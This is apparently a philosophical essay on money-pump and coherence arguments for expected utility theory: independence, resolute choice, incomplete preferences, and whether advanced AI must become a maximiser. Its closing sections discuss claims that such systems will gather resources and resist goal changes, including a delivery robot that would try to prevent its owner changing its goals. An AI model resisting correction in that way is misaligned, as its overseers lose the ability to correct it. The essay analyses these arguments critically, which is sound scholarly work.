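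One might object that the agent couldn't have had the gamble for free, because it had no way to make its later self take it. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers this objection for cyclic preferences. Paying does seem rational given the agent's preferences, but the argument is against those preferences, and they prevent it from carrying out the free plan.

The example relies on a preference between the certain million and the gamble on its own, a comparison that Allais's four lotteries don't include. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, notes that a person can have the usual preferences about the four lotteries without this extra one. But he also adapts an argument by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa that targets the usual preferences alone.

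Suppose a fair coin determines which lottery the agent holds, lottery 3 on heads and lottery 2 on tails. After the toss, a trader will offer to exchange lottery 3 for lottery 4, or lottery 2 for lottery 1, for $2,000. The agent would accept either exchange. But before the toss, it has a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, whether or not it goes on to make these exchanges. It will therefore pay $1,000 before the toss to prevent the later offers, although it could have refused every offer and paid nothing. The argument doesn't depend on the agent being indifferent to risk, because the chances of each prize are the same with and without the fee.

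These money pumps apply to agents whose preferences reverse. The independence axiom also rules out an agent that prefers the certain million to the gamble but is indifferent between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Gustafsson derives a reversal from this case by reducing the million to an amount the agent still prefers to the gamble, say $999,000. The agent prefers an 11% chance of $1 million to an 11% chance of $999,000, so by transitivity it prefers the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $999,000. The first pump then works as before. His argument for the full axiom also assumes completeness, because without it an agent might neither prefer one chance to the other nor be indifferent between them.

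### Hammond's theorem

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved a theorem that reaches independence without fees or traders. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, describes the approach informally. It starts from a behaviour norm, which specifies the acceptable moves at every choice in every decision tree, and there must always be at least one. Hammond doesn't assume that the norm comes from a preference ordering. He makes three main assumptions about it:

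- *Unrestricted domain.* The norm covers every possible finite decision tree whose branches end in consequences from a given set.
- *Consistency in subtrees.* At any choice within a tree, the acceptable moves are the same as they would be if the tree began there.
- *Consequentialism.* The lotteries an agent may end up with depend only on which lotteries the tree makes available, and not on how the tree arranges the choices.

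He also requires every chance branch to have a probability above zero.

To see how independence follows, suppose the norm selects A when A and B are the only options. Consider a tree in which the agent faces this choice with probability p and otherwise gets C. Consistency in subtrees means the agent still chooses A if it reaches the choice, so the tree as a whole gives it A with probability p and C otherwise. A second tree offers an immediate choice between that lottery and the one with B in place of A. The same two lotteries are available in both trees, so by consequentialism the agent must choose the one with A in the second tree too, as independence requires.

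The ordering follows in a similar way. Suppose an agent faces either a direct choice among x, y and z or a tree in which it first takes x or moves on to a choice between y and z. By consequentialism, the same options are acceptable in both cases. The contraction condition on choice functions follows, because if y is acceptable from all three, it must be acceptable at the later choice, and therefore from y and z alone. The expansion condition follows too. If y and z are both acceptable at the later choice, and one of them is acceptable from all three, then moving on is an acceptable first step, so the other is also acceptable from all three. Together the two conditions give a complete and transitive ranking. If behaviour also varies continuously with the probabilities, the agent must maximise expected utility.

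If offered each choice separately, all three agents would take the certain million over the gamble, and a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. In the original tree, without the binding offer, the naive and sophisticated agents take the million if the 11% event occurs, as they would if the tree began there. They satisfy consistency in subtrees but violate consequentialism, because they end up with the lottery they would have rejected in a direct choice. The resolute agent takes the gamble after the 11% event, so it ends up with the lottery it would have chosen directly. It satisfies consequentialism but violates consistency in subtrees, because it would refuse the gamble if the tree began at that point.

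Hammond objects that on the main alternatives to expected utility theory, agents risk revising their plans when nothing unforeseen has happened. This is true of the naive agent, but the resolute agent doesn't revise its plan. In his 2022 version of the theorem, Hammond replaces the norm with a relation that specifies which of any two options an agent would regret taking, and asks whether an agent guided by it can avoid foreseeable regret in every tree. He excludes regret due to bad luck, so the resolute agent's 1 in 11 chance of getting nothing doesn't count against it. Its choice to take the gamble still counts against it, because the relation between the two options has to apply wherever they come up. Someone who rejects consistency in subtrees will reject this requirement too.

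### Does a risk still matter after it has passed?

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina rejects consistency in subtrees. He calls the assumption he rejects "consequentialism", but it is closer to Hammond's consistency in subtrees than to what Hammond calls consequentialism. Machina holds that a risk an agent has borne but that didn't come about is gone in the sense of having been consumed, but still relevant. Once the agent has come through an 89% chance of nothing, it should have the same preference between the million and the gamble as it had when that risk was still ahead. It therefore still prefers the gamble and has no reason to abandon its plan.

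His best-known example is a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. The coin lands in Abigail's favour. If the tree began at this point, the mother would want to toss a coin, but she has already tossed one, so she gives Abigail the treat. This seems reasonable, yet the two situations differ only in a branch of the tree that she can no longer reach.

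Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it without one. Once we describe the outcomes properly, the mother's preferences don't depend on what might have happened. This is convincing in the mother's case, but it doesn't settle the Allais case, where we stipulated that the agent cares only about its money. Machina can accept that stipulation. On his view, the agent evaluates its chances of each sum as a whole, including those that have already passed, so it can value the same sums differently depending on the risks that came before.

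The philosopher Edward McClennen defends resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). According to *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?*, he questions two premises of the exploitation arguments, plan reduction and separability. Plan reduction is roughly the idea that an agent should value a plan by the prospect it offers. Separability requires the agent to evaluate the rest of a decision tree as if it were a new tree, which is close to Hammond's consistency in subtrees. A resolute agent values its plan by its prospect but does not evaluate the later choice as if it began a new tree.

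### Gustafsson's reply to resolute choice

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice stops seeming plausible once we ask how it works. The agent might take the gamble even though, all things considered, it prefers the million. He thinks this is plainly irrational, because the descriptions of the outcomes already include everything the agent cares about. The philosopher David Gauthier had defended such choices because the plan gives the agent a better prospect than it would have had without the plan. Gustafsson replies that this was a reason to adopt the plan but not to carry it out, since by then the alternative is the certain million, which the agent prefers.

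The agent might instead change its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it wants the gamble when the time comes. It then avoids the loss, but only by giving up one of the preferences that led to it. Gustafsson counts this as a success for the argument. He says the same about the finding that people don't let themselves be money-pumped repeatedly, if they escape by revising their preferences.

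Changing one's preferences is also an extra option at the start that the original tree doesn't include. If we add it, we can also attach a penalty large enough to deter the agent from taking it. Gustafsson makes a similar point about agents that adopt a plan and then become unable to depart from it. When Odysseus has himself tied to the mast, he takes a different option from sailing past the Sirens untied, whereas our agent is still free to choose either the million or the gamble.

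The agent might also care about keeping to its plans, either as part of its ordinary preferences or through a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson thinks that such a second-order preference belongs in the agent's overall ranking anyway. Taking the million after planning to gamble is then a different outcome from taking it without a plan, and the agent may rank it lower. Gustafsson doesn't deny that such preferences would protect the agent, but he considers them irrational, because merely having made a plan is no reason to carry it out. He acknowledges that this restricts what people may prefer, which a purely formal decision theory would not do. His defence of independence therefore needs the kind of norm that Broome used to decide which differences make different outcomes.

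Gustafsson's general principle is that whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that an agent can still reach. This is quite persuasive for an agent that cares only about money, because having avoided an 89% chance of nothing doesn't change what the million or the gamble will pay. But in the tree with the binding offer, an agent that has the resolute agent's preferences and follows Gustafsson's principle ends up $1,000 worse off whatever happens. The money pump was supposed to show that breaking independence is costly, and the resolute agent avoids that cost. Gustafsson therefore has to criticise it for acting against its preference rather than for losing money.

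### What does the resolute agent prefer?

The complaint makes sense on the mentalist reading, because the agent's preference for the million is a real attitude that it acts against when it takes the gamble. Its preferences break the independence axiom, but it still avoids any sure loss. Gustafsson understands preference this way, as a disposition to have a "psychologically real mental ranking" of the options if one compared them.

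On the behavioural reading, we might say that because the agent takes the gamble, it prefers the gamble. It then hasn't acted against any preference, and there is no such thing as resolute choice in McClennen's sense. Its behaviour in this tree alone wouldn't suggest a violation of independence, because an expected utility maximiser with utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 for $0, $1 million and $5 million would also refuse the binding and take the gamble.

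A behaviourist could instead define the agent's preference as what it would choose if offered only the million and the gamble, with no earlier draw. Hammond defines preference between two options this way in his 2022 paper, and Savage's definition is close to this. Under this definition, the agent prefers the million and breaks independence, and the behaviourist can say that it acts against its preference in the tree. But this means only that it chooses one option after the draw and would choose the other without it. To call that irrational, the behaviourist has to assume consistency in subtrees, which is the point in dispute.

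The two behavioural definitions differ on whether the million after the draw is the same option as the million without it. The agent's dispositions don't settle this, since both definitions are consistent with all of them. A mentalist might test what the agent really wants by erasing its memory of the plan and the draw and seeing whether it takes the million. If it does, the mentalist will say that the agent preferred the million all along and that the plan had kept it from acting on that preference. A behaviourist can reply that an agent with no memory of the draw faces a different choice.

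## Must an agent with incomplete preferences lose out?

Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore avoids all of them, unless a further argument shows that incomplete preferences by themselves make the agent lose out.

Completeness rules out preferential gaps. Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg (A) or her long-lost wedding album (B), and doesn't regard either as at least as good as the other. She isn't indifferent, because adding a dollar to the egg wouldn't make her prefer it to the album. Let A+ be the egg plus a dollar, and A− the egg if she has to pay a dollar for it. She prefers A+ to A, and A to A−, but has no preference between B and any of the three.

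### Completeness or transitivity

The economist Michael Mandler argued in *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001) that rationality implies either completeness or transitivity, depending on what preferences are, but not both. He developed the idea in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005).

If we define the woman's preferences by her choices, they are almost automatically complete. When she has to take the egg or the album, she takes one, and we count it as preferred. But her preferences needn't be transitive. Suppose she keeps what she has unless she is offered something she judges better. If she has A, she turns down B. If she has B, she turns down A+. But she would swap A for A+, because she judges A+ better. Going by her choices, she prefers A to B, B to A+, and A+ to A. Nobody can use this cycle to take her money, because she only swaps what she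 has for something she judges better.

If her preferences are instead her judgements about what is better for her, transitivity is much easier to defend. It would be strange to think A+ better than A, and A better than A−, but not A+ better than A−. But she may have no judgement about the egg and the album, and it isn't clear why rationality should require her to form one. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes a single relation that is both complete and transitive, and Mandler argues that neither definition gives us one. Nishimura and Ok (2018) respond by giving each agent two relations: one for the comparisons the agent finds easy, which is transitive but may be incomplete, and one for its choices, which is complete but may be intransitive.

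In *The Rationality of Choice* (2025), Mandler argues that keeping the status quo protects an agent on either definition, and that it explains several habits that behavioural economists regard as anomalies. One is the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. If someone can't compare a mug with any sum between $3 and $7, she will pay at most $3 for it but won't sell it for less than $7. *Choices without preferences* (2025), in *Psychological Review*, explains the endowment effect similarly and extends the approach to the sunk cost effect. These explanations show that such habits needn't be irrational, but they don't show that people have incomplete preferences. The mug's owner might have a complete ranking in which losing a mug matters more than gaining one. Mandler objects to explanations of that kind because a theorist who gives people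 a new preference for each situation can fit anything they do.

The status quo rule also has a drawback. Suppose the woman has the egg and knows that if she swaps it for the album, someone will then offer her A+. Under the rule she refuses the album, so she ends up with A when she could have had A+.

### Telling a gap from indifference

Savage tested for indifference by adding a small bonus to one option and seeing whether the person then chose it. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley uses the same test to tell gaps from indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten $1 bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. The woman sometimes takes the egg and sometimes the album, and still does when the egg comes with a dollar, although she always takes the egg with the dollar (A+) over the egg alone (A).

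These choices don't quite prove that she has a gap. We could also describe her as indifferent between A+ and B, and between B and A, while preferring A+ to A, which would make her preferences complete but intransitive. Larger menus don't settle this either. She finds A− and B both acceptable when they are the only options, but if we add A, B is still acceptable and A− is not. This breaks Sen's expansion condition, so no complete and transitive ranking fits her choices, but we still can't tell which property is missing.

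Mandler accepts in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (2009) that behaviour in one-shot choices can't distinguish indifference from incompleteness. He distinguishes them by sequences of trades. An agent that only swaps options between which it is indifferent will never end up with something worse than it started with, but an agent that swaps options separated by a gap may. The woman can exchange one pot of ten dollars for the other as often as she likes, but if she trades the egg for the album and then the album for A−, she has lost a dollar.

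A gap in an agent's preferences may also not show up in her choices. Suppose the woman always takes the album when she can't compare it with the alternative, and takes the egg only when it comes with at least $1,000, because she judges that combination to be better than the album. Her choices then fit a complete ranking in which the album is worth slightly less than the egg plus $1,000. Her preferences are complete on the behavioural reading but not on the mentalist one, because she doesn't judge the album to be better than the egg even though she chooses it.

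### Trading A for B, and B for A−

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the standard money pump against incomplete preferences in 1997. An agent starts with A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A−. It has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, so it might make both swaps and end up with A− when it could have kept A.

In the money pump for cyclic preferences, the agent wanted every trade. Here it has no preference for or against either trade, so it could refuse one without going against anything it wants. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that trades A for B has turned down A, so it must refuse A− and keep B.

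Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This would be a problem only if the agent preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would have kept X because it would have foreseen that turning X down left only worse options.

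Like resolute choice, the rule makes the agent's choice depend on an option it can no longer have. But the resolute agent took a gamble even though it preferred a certain million, whereas this agent doesn't prefer A− to B. So Gustafsson's complaint that resolute agents act against their preferences doesn't apply to this agent.

Another of Gustafsson's arguments also relies on his principle that only the options still within reach matter. Under this principle, taking A− can't be irrational once B is the only alternative. But going from A to B to A− is irrational as a whole, and he holds that an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice, so the mistake must be giving up A. He concludes that an agent should always keep A rather than move on to a choice between A− and B, and uses this requirement to build a money pump in which the agent's preferences force it to lose.

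One reader of Thornley's essay found the requirement implausible. Suppose you can't compare apples with bananas, and can either take a banana now or go on to a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana. Gustafsson says you should take the banana now, because you might otherwise end up with the worse one. But a tiny risk of that needn't decide the matter, as it would if apples and bananas were exactly equal in value. You can also go on and take the apple. This reply seems right to me, unless we already accept that an agent must ignore the options it has turned down.

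Thornley had to amend his rule for cases involving chance. Suppose an agent turns down a guaranteed $40 for a 60% chance of $100, and gets nothing. Someone then offers it $39. Under the original rule it would have to refuse, because $39 is worse than the $40 it turned down. Thornley restricted the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned the option down.

Whether an agent loses out also depends on whether it knows what is coming. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C, so that its strict preferences aren't transitive. It might choose C over A, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, ending up with A but two pennies poorer. An agent that foresaw the trades would have taken A at the start. But Thornley said in the discussion that he had become less convinced that we can assume such foresight when predicting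 what advanced AI systems will do, and that they may therefore have reason to have transitive preferences. He added that surprises can also hurt an agent with complete preferences, which may turn down A because it expects a choice between A− and A+, and then find that A+ isn't on offer.

### Are there coherence theorems?

Writers on advanced AI have often claimed that certain theorems imply that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley looked up the results they cited and found that none of them implies this.

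| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that meet certain axioms have an expected utility representation | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone can exploit an agent whose degrees of belief break the probability axioms, or that updates them wrongly | Any constraint on preferences |
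| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions have the structure of probabilities | Preferences and dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who said he had shown that an agent without vulnerabilities must maximise expected utility. Thornley first objects that Omohundro overlooked completeness, and so treated preferences without cycles as if they ranked every pair of options. Thornley also argues that the claim is false, not just unproved, because an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies by following Thornley's rule.

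Some objections were about terminology. Habryka, a commenter, uses "coherence theorem" loosely for any proof that an agent following certain principles has a certain property, which would include the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. He compared Thornley's title to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Thornley replied that people could use the term however they liked, but that the argument about AI needs a theorem connecting the axioms to dominated strategies. This seems right to me, though the title made the objection likely.

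Habryka also doubted that anyone had claimed every advanced AI must be an expected utility maximiser, since a powerful system might break an axiom only in a trivial case that never arises. But Thornley was arguing against the weaker claim that any agent that isn't an expected utility maximiser pursues a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed his own theorem. If an agent has cyclic preferences, he would make it pay to go round the cycle. If it can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him complete a money pump, and he expected it not to object. Having established completeness and transitivity this way, he would use the complete class theorem for the rest of the argument. Thornley answered that an agent following his own rule would object to some of the swaps, and that the pump against cycles rules out only cyclic preferences,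 which is weaker than establishing transitivity.

Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example, suggesting that by Thornley's reasoning a rock, which has no preferences, would also count as incoherent but undominated. Thornley replied that we can represent a rock as indifferent between everything, which is a complete ranking. His own example was an agent as powerful as you like, with a gap between B and both A and A−. Yudkowsky objected that an agent is also dominated if it passes up free money. That is a good objection to the status quo rule, under which the woman keeps A when she could have had A+. It may also apply to Thornley's rule, taken literally, because someone who keeps A from the start hasn't previously turned down A+.

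*Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023) is an attempt to find a true version of the claim. It is about games in which a player acts repeatedly without knowing some hidden fact. In such games, a strategy can fail to maximise expected utility without being dominated. Suppose the hidden fact is a whole number. The player can refuse to bet and get 0, or bet by naming a number and get −1 if it is the hidden one and +1 otherwise. Refusing isn't dominated, because every bet loses in one case. But refusing doesn't maximise expected utility. There are infinitely many numbers, so some must have less than a one in two million chance of being the hidden one. Betting on one of those has positive expected utility, even if losing is a million times as bad as winning is good.

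This counterexample depends on infinity rather than on gaps in the player's preferences, since the player prefers +1 to 0 and 0 to −1. The essay says the complete class theorem proves the claim for games in which only the first action matters. This presumably requires a finite number of actions, because otherwise the player could name the number on the first turn. The essay leaves open whether the claim holds for games with a fixed maximum length. One reader objected that refusing every bet that could lose is a foolish strategy even if it isn't dominated. If so, avoiding dominated strategies is too weak a test of whether an agent is doing well.

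### Planning with gaps

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a rule for avoiding both ways of losing out. He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain.

Petersen starts from a choice rule in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), by the philosopher Richard Bradley. Bradley holds that rational preferences don't have to be complete or transitive, as long as they contain no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons in which at least one is strict. Afriat's theorem uses the same condition. Under Bradley's rule, the agent first eliminates every option that it likes less than some other option. It then eliminates any remaining option if it is indifferent between that option and an eliminated one, and repeats this step until it can eliminate no more. For example, if it prefers X to Y,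 is indifferent between Y and Z, and can't compare X with Z, it eliminates Y and then Z.

Petersen has the agent apply Bradley's rule, at each choice, to the whole plans still open to it. The agent also remembers the plans that were open earlier, and may pick any surviving plan that wasn't worse than any of them. In Chang's money pump, the agent can keep A, swap it for B and stop, or swap twice and get A−. The last plan is worse than the first, so the agent never follows it, even after it has reached the choice between B and A−. If the second offer is A+ instead, the agent rules out keeping A, so it doesn't pass up the free dollar.

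Petersen proves that an agent using this rule is invulnerable when it knows the outcome of every choice, whether it makes a new plan at each step or reasons backwards from its last choice. An agent that reasons backwards with Bradley's rule alone can still be vulnerable, so it needs the memory too. When events are uncertain, an agent that replans at each step is safe as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards is safe without this restriction.

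The agent can compare gambles using several utility functions, and prefer one gamble to another only when every function ranks it higher. For example, one function might give A, A− and B utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and another might give them 2, 1 and 3. Both rank A above A−, but the first ranks B lowest and the second ranks it highest.

It isn't obvious that agents with gaps should compare gambles in this way. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes contains the egg and which contains the album. You can have the first box, or the second box and a dollar. However the coin lands, you will be comparing the egg with the album, and adding a dollar to one doesn't make you prefer it. This suggests that you needn't prefer the second option. But that option gives you an even chance of the egg and a dollar or the album and a dollar, while the first gives you an even chance of the egg or the album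 alone, which is plainly worse. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that rationality requires you to prefer the second option. An agent with several utility functions does prefer it, because the dollar raises the expected value of every one of them.

### Does the agent come to look as if its preferences were complete?

An agent that follows one of these rules has to act consistently with its past choices. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Thornley's essay, pointed out that such an agent may have internal preference gaps and a memory but behave as if its preferences were complete. A commenter called Lucius made the behaviourist argument that decision theory is about what agents do, so an agent whose behaviour fits a complete ranking has complete preferences.

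Thornley replied that we can't predict behaviour without first fixing the outcomes, as with the traveller's round trip. Once we have fixed them, we can tell from an agent's choices alone that its preferences are incomplete. An agent that has turned down A for B must refuse A−, but it can still choose either B or A+. Thornley conceded that after a wide enough variety of choices the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, though this might take a very long time or never happen.

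Petersen calls this narrowing of the agent's options "trammelling", and thinks it doesn't occur when the agent knows the whole decision tree, even if some events in the tree are uncertain. His example is a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will get there, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay. It could have set off towards the water, and might do so next time.

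Trammelling can occur when the agent meets choices it had never considered. Suppose it takes B over A, believing that this is its last choice, and is then unexpectedly offered A−. It has to refuse, although it can't compare A− with B. Petersen proves that trammelling is limited when the options fall into classes and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. The agent can then still choose arbitrarily among at least one option from each class. With eggs and albums of various qualities, for example, it would always be free to choose between the best egg and the best album.

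That limit assumes that comparability is transitive, which isn't true of most gaps in people's preferences. The woman can't compare the egg with the album, but she would surely prefer the egg with a million dollars to either. Both are therefore comparable with the richer egg but not with each other, so her options don't fall into separate classes and Petersen's count doesn't apply to her. His other results don't need this assumption. One is that an agent with transitive preferences stays free to choose between options it can't compare, as long as nothing it has been offered is better than any of them.

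One reader objected that Petersen had only moved the trammelling to the beginning, because once the agent picks a plan, it acts as if it had a complete ranking that favours that plan. The reader argued that, for some purposes, the agent's actual behaviour matters rather than what else it was free to do. Petersen replied that an agent offered A, A+ and B might take B today and A+ tomorrow, so anyone who inferred from the first choice that it prefers B would make bad predictions.

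### A reason to fill the gaps

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them. Wentworth had earlier thought that an agent could safely leave its preferences incomplete if it only traded for something it preferred. He changed his mind after Nate Soares argued that such an agent could do better by making a contract with itself.

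In their example, the agent is a committee of two people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. John's utilities are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy. David's are 3 for anchovy, 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom. They both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the committee has no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

Here is a simple case with numbers. Suppose there is an even chance that they will start with mushroom and be offered only anchovy, or start with anchovy and be offered only pepperoni. They can decide in advance which offers to accept:

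| Plan | What they end up with | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | Mushroom or anchovy | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accept both offers | Anchovy or pepperoni | 2 | 2.5 |
| Accept only anchovy | Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Accept only pepperoni | Mushroom or pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |

If each of them vetoes any swap he dislikes, they refuse both offers. Each would do better if they agreed to accept both offers, because this replaces mushroom with pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. If the second situation is twice as likely as the first, accepting both offers gives David no advantage over refusing both. But they can still both benefit by agreeing to accept pepperoni half the time, which keeps the chance of anchovy the same. Wentworth and Lorell claim that whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either,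 some contract of this kind gives it a better prospect. They conclude that such agents will tend to commit themselves to more complete preferences, until they maximise a single utility function.

The argument works against the veto rule, but an agent following Petersen's rule wouldn't need the contract. It would compare the four plans at the start and rule out refusing both offers, because accepting both has higher utility under each of its utility functions. It could then follow any of the other three plans without changing its preferences.

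Each of those three plans also fits a complete ranking. Accepting both offers, for example, fits a ranking with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. The agent rejects the only plan that fits no complete ranking. Following that plan would mean ranking mushroom at least as high as anchovy, and anchovy at least as high as pepperoni, although the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom. More generally, if an agent has a finite number of plans and utility functions, and can choose between plans at random, every undominated plan maximises some weighted average of the agent's utility functions. So within a single decision tree that it foresees completely, an agent that avoids losing out will always act like some expected utility maximiser.

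So Wentworth and Lorell are largely right about behaviour in any one such tree, and Petersen is right that the agent's preferences needn't change. On the behavioural reading, the gap can appear only when we compare several fresh starts, if the agent accepts both offers in one and only the anchovy in another. On the mentalist reading, the agent has a gap even if it follows the same plan every time.

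Wentworth and Lorell list several difficulties with their own argument. The value of a pizza may depend on what the agent can later exchange it for, and John and David may disagree about which offers are likely. They also admit it is odd for the committee to think ahead when it signs the contract but ignore the future when it trades. They suggest that this makes more sense if someone else plans ahead, such as a designer who chooses the preferences of an agent that will trade without foresight. Such a designer has a reason to fill the gaps in the agent's preferences, but an agent that can plan for itself can keep those gaps.

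## What would each reading establish about advanced AI?

Wentworth and Lorell's designer fills the gaps in an agent's preferences because those gaps make the agent waste things the designer wants. A well-known argument about advanced AI generalises this. According to this argument, designers, rivals or the system itself will remove whatever makes the system waste resources, so we can predict before anyone has built it that it will end up looking like an expected utility maximiser.

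Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, and that almost all of them will then protect those functions from modification. He called such tendencies drives, meaning that they appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he explained why a system needs a utility function, using the example of a program that plays both chess and checkers. To decide which game to play, the program needs some way to weigh one against the other.

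Yudkowsky's version, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, is about how a system looks to us rather than what it contains. He argues that strong and general optimisation will remove any wasteful pattern that people could easily predict. A system with shifting drives might notice that it has paid for a circular taxi ride and change itself, or its programmers might notice and change it. He gave a 75% probability that an AI powerful enough to matter to humanity's survival will have gone through such optimisation. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that if a powerful machine goes in a circle because avoiding it is too hard to compute, we won't see the circle either.

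*AI prediction case study 5* criticises Omohundro and correctly points out that the expected utility theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser. But it also says the theorem proves that agents that aren't maximisers are exploitable, which only money-pump arguments try to show.

### The argument in five steps

Both versions have roughly this form:

1. If a system's preferences break the axioms, some series of choices would make it give up something it values for nothing.
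2. A capable enough system won't give things up for nothing.
3. So its preferences obey the axioms.
4. So it acts as if it maximised expected utility.
5. So it gathers resources, protects itself and resists changes to its goals.

We can test these steps with an example from Katja Grace's essay for AI Impacts. Assistant-Bot buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered.

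On the behavioural reading, whether the bot has broken the axioms depends on what we count as an outcome. If the outcomes are memberships and money, its choices look inconsistent and step 1 has some content. If they are whole histories, the bot's purchases fit a utility function that ranks this exact series first, and any other behaviour would fit a function built the same way. Steps 1 to 4 then hold for every system, including Shah's twitching robot, which doesn't gather resources or protect itself, so step 5 doesn't follow from them.

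On the mentalist reading, the outcomes are whatever the bot cares about. Suppose it wants better memberships and more money, but weighs them differently each time it compares them. An engineer could stop the loss by adding a rule against taking the evening discount after an upgrade, without changing the bot's inconsistent weights. If rules like this blocked every such loss, the bot's attitudes would still break the axioms, and step 1 would be false. A behaviourist would say the rule had changed the bot's preferences.

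| Step | Preferences as choice dispositions | Preferences as inner attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Breaking the axioms brings a loss | Close to true by definition for simple cycles, if we fix the outcomes as money and goods; empty if the outcomes are whole histories | False unless the system acts on its attitudes |
| 2. Capable systems avoid such losses | Plausible for losses that designers or rivals measure | Plausible for losses that the system notices and minds |
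| 3. Its preferences obey the axioms | Follows only if steps 1 and 2 cover every axiom and every possible series of offers | Needs the same, but step 1 is harder to defend |
| 4. It acts as if it maximised expected utility | Follows from the theorem | Follows only if it acts on its attitudes |
| 5. It gathers resources and resists change | Depends on the utility function | Plausible if it wants things that resources help it to get |

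The argument is most persuasive when "preference" changes its meaning between steps 4 and 5. In steps 1 to 4, we take it to mean what the system chooses, because designers and rivals can act on that, but in step 5 we take it to mean what the system wants. The meaning of "outcome" changes too. When we look for losses, it means money or goods, but the theorem allows it to mean anything.

Whether an agent that maximises expected utility resists changes to its goals depends on its utility function. Suppose such an agent is a delivery robot that expects to deliver 1,000 parcels this year, or only 200 if its owner changes its goals. If its utility is the number of parcels delivered, it will try to prevent the change. If its utility is 1 for following a policy that includes accepting the change, and 0 otherwise, it will accept the change.

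### Bales on predicting behaviour

In 2023 the philosopher Adam Bales examined the argument with a focus on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is roughly as capable as people at all cognitive tasks. He treats preferences as dispositions to choose, but this doesn't make him a behaviourist about minds. He wants to predict what such systems will do, and he thinks that for this purpose it doesn't matter whether they calculate expected utilities or only act as if they did.

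Bales rejects all three premises he finds in the argument. The first, *Exploitability*, is that a money pump supports each axiom. The second, *Avoidance*, is that advanced AI won't be open to any of these pumps. The third, *Informativeness*, is that it helps us to know that a system acts as if it maximised expected utility.

The argument from exploitability fails because nobody has found a money pump that works against agents who violate continuity. Suppose an agent prefers $100 to $40 and $40 to the death of a stranger, and would rather have the $40 than any gamble between the $100 and the death, however small the chance of the death. These preferences violate the continuity axiom. If the agent also prefers $99.99 to $40, it will pay a cent to remove a one in ten chance of the death from a gamble for $100, and will still pay a cent when the chance is one in a billion. But the cent removes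 a risk of the death, so the agent hasn't suffered a sure loss. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation.

Bales doubts that advanced AI would also avoid quasi-exploitation. If a system assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, it would pay something to avoid any chance of it. It still wouldn't be an easy victim, because a swindler who asked for £100 to prevent infinite suffering would have to persuade the system that this was the best use of the money. Another response is to drop continuity. Formal models of agents without it exist, but they may rule out too little to be useful. Bales is more sympathetic to keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption.

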